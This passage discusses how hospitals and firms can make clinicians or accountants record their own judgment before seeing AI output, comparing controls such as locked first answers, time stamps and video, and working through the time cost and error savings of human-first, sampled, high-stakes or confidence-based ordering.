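There is less evidence about people opening the software too early. Gleeson and colleagues raised this concern about young radiologists on call but didn't measure it, and the large US mammography studies didn't record when radiologists switched on the marks. The physicians' provisional scores showed little sign that people who expect help are careless in their first readings. But the physicians knew researchers would study their answers, which may have made them more careful than usual.

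### Locks, time stamps and audits

Asking for a first answer without requiring it is the weakest way to get one. A prompt published by Lopez and colleagues tells the AI to ask clinicians, before it begins, whether they would like to upload their own assessment. Clinicians who decline still get the AI's analysis, and any assessment they do upload may influence that analysis.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a stricter control, in which the software would show the language model's panel only after accountants had recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence. A separate program checks whether these steps happened in order. The paper doesn't include a working platform for accountants, and it leaves open whether recording a conclusion first would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong answer.

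Researchers can also ask for recordings. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants gave a first impression, clicked a button to see the AI's answer, and had to submit videos for each question. They were told not to use chatbots for their research.

| Control | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request in a prompt | The person had a chance to answer first | People who decline |
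| Hidden AI panel | This software showed nothing before the first answer | Token answers, and AI on another device |
| Locked first answer, as in Iussich and colleagues' study | Nobody rewrote the answer afterwards | A careless first reading |
| Time stamps | The order of events and the time between them | Whether the person was working or taking a break |
| Video | What the person did on camera | Anything off camera, unless someone notices it |

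Time stamps need careful interpretation because a long interval may include a break. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that anyone who spent more than 15 minutes on an image had taken a break, and they excluded these cases, about 3% of the total, from the timings. A very short first reading is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the reader made little effort or that the case was easy.

None of these controls shows whether the first judgment was any good, but an audit of many cases can give some indication. Very short first readings followed by many changes suggest token answers. If people see the AI's answers early, their first answers should share more of its mistakes. Suppose a radiologist makes the same mistake as the AI on 2% of cases when working without it, but on 6% in human-first order. The radiologist may have seen the AI's answers early, or may have picked up its habits from previous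 cases. The hospital would also need some readings done entirely without the AI to detect careless first readings.

### What an extra minute has to achieve

An extra 60 seconds on each of 10,000 cases adds up to 167 hours. With the 174 seconds that Taylor and colleagues measured, the total would be 483 hours.

To judge whether the 167 hours are worthwhile, a hospital needs to know the net number of errors avoided. Suppose the AI is wrong on 500 of the 10,000 cases, and human-first order stops clinicians from accepting 20 of those wrong answers but leads them to reject 8 right answers they would otherwise have accepted. The hospital then avoids 12 errors, or one for about every 14 hours spent. If an hour costs $200 and an error costs $5,000, the time costs about $33,000 and avoiding the errors saves $60,000. The hospital would break even if it avoided about seven errors.

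The net figure can also be negative. On the veterinary radiologists' most reliably labelled findings, accuracy was 4 points higher with human-first order than with concurrent display when the AI was wrong, and 2 points lower when it was right. Those differences could be due to chance. If they held for these 10,000 cases, human-first order would avoid 20 errors but add 190, so the hospital would pay for 167 hours and have 170 more errors.

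If clinicians are scarce, their wages understate the cost. At three minutes per case, they could read another 3,300 cases in 167 hours.

### Using human-first order selectively

A hospital could use human-first order on a random 10% of cases, which would take 17 hours instead of 167. This would protect only those cases, but it would also show how accurate clinicians are without the AI and how they respond to it. It would measure over-reliance only roughly. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, the sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 wrong answers, so a measured over-reliance of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

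The software shouldn't reveal which cases are in the sample until the clinician opens them. Once a case is open, the missing AI panel shows that it is in the sample, and the clinician may take more care than usual. Mixing the orders may also affect the other 90% of cases. In the experiment with alien puzzles, people who got a random mix sometimes relied more on wrong concurrent advice.

Another option is to require people to commit first only in *high-stakes cases*. The accounting protocol covers only material judgments, those important enough to affect people who rely on the accounts. If 5% of the 10,000 cases qualified, the extra minute per case would add about 8 hours. This works only if people can recognise the stakes in advance, as a judge can when a hearing could lead to detention. A radiologist doesn't know which routine scan contains a cancer. The benefit may also be small, since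 the veterinary radiologists showed little anchoring on critical findings even when they saw the AI output alongside the case.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest choosing the order according to the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI is uncertain on 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and these include 300 of its 500 mistakes. Using human-first order on these cases would again take 17 hours, but it would cover 60% of the AI's mistakes, compared with about 10% for a random sample. The AI would make the other 200 mistakes confidently, and the veterinary radiologists agreed with AI flags more often as the AI's confidence rose. Seeing an answer at the start would also tell clinicians that the AI was confident, which could make them even less likely to question it. The approach fails if the AI is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

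Fogliato and colleagues also propose keeping concurrent display but asking radiologists to explain why when they disagree with a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding. This adds time only in those cases, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so it could increase over-reliance on the AI.

Having clinicians read every case unaided and interrupting them only when the AI disagrees may take less time than adding a second step to every case. The German screening software does this when a radiologist marks a mammogram as normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious. Its alerts appeared for 2,233 of 260,739 women. At one minute each, they would take 37 hours, compared with about 4,300 hours for a one-minute second step for every woman. The saving is largest where clinicians already read every case without AI, because the first reading then adds no work. A hospital that has shortened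 readings by showing AI results alongside the images would lose that saving.
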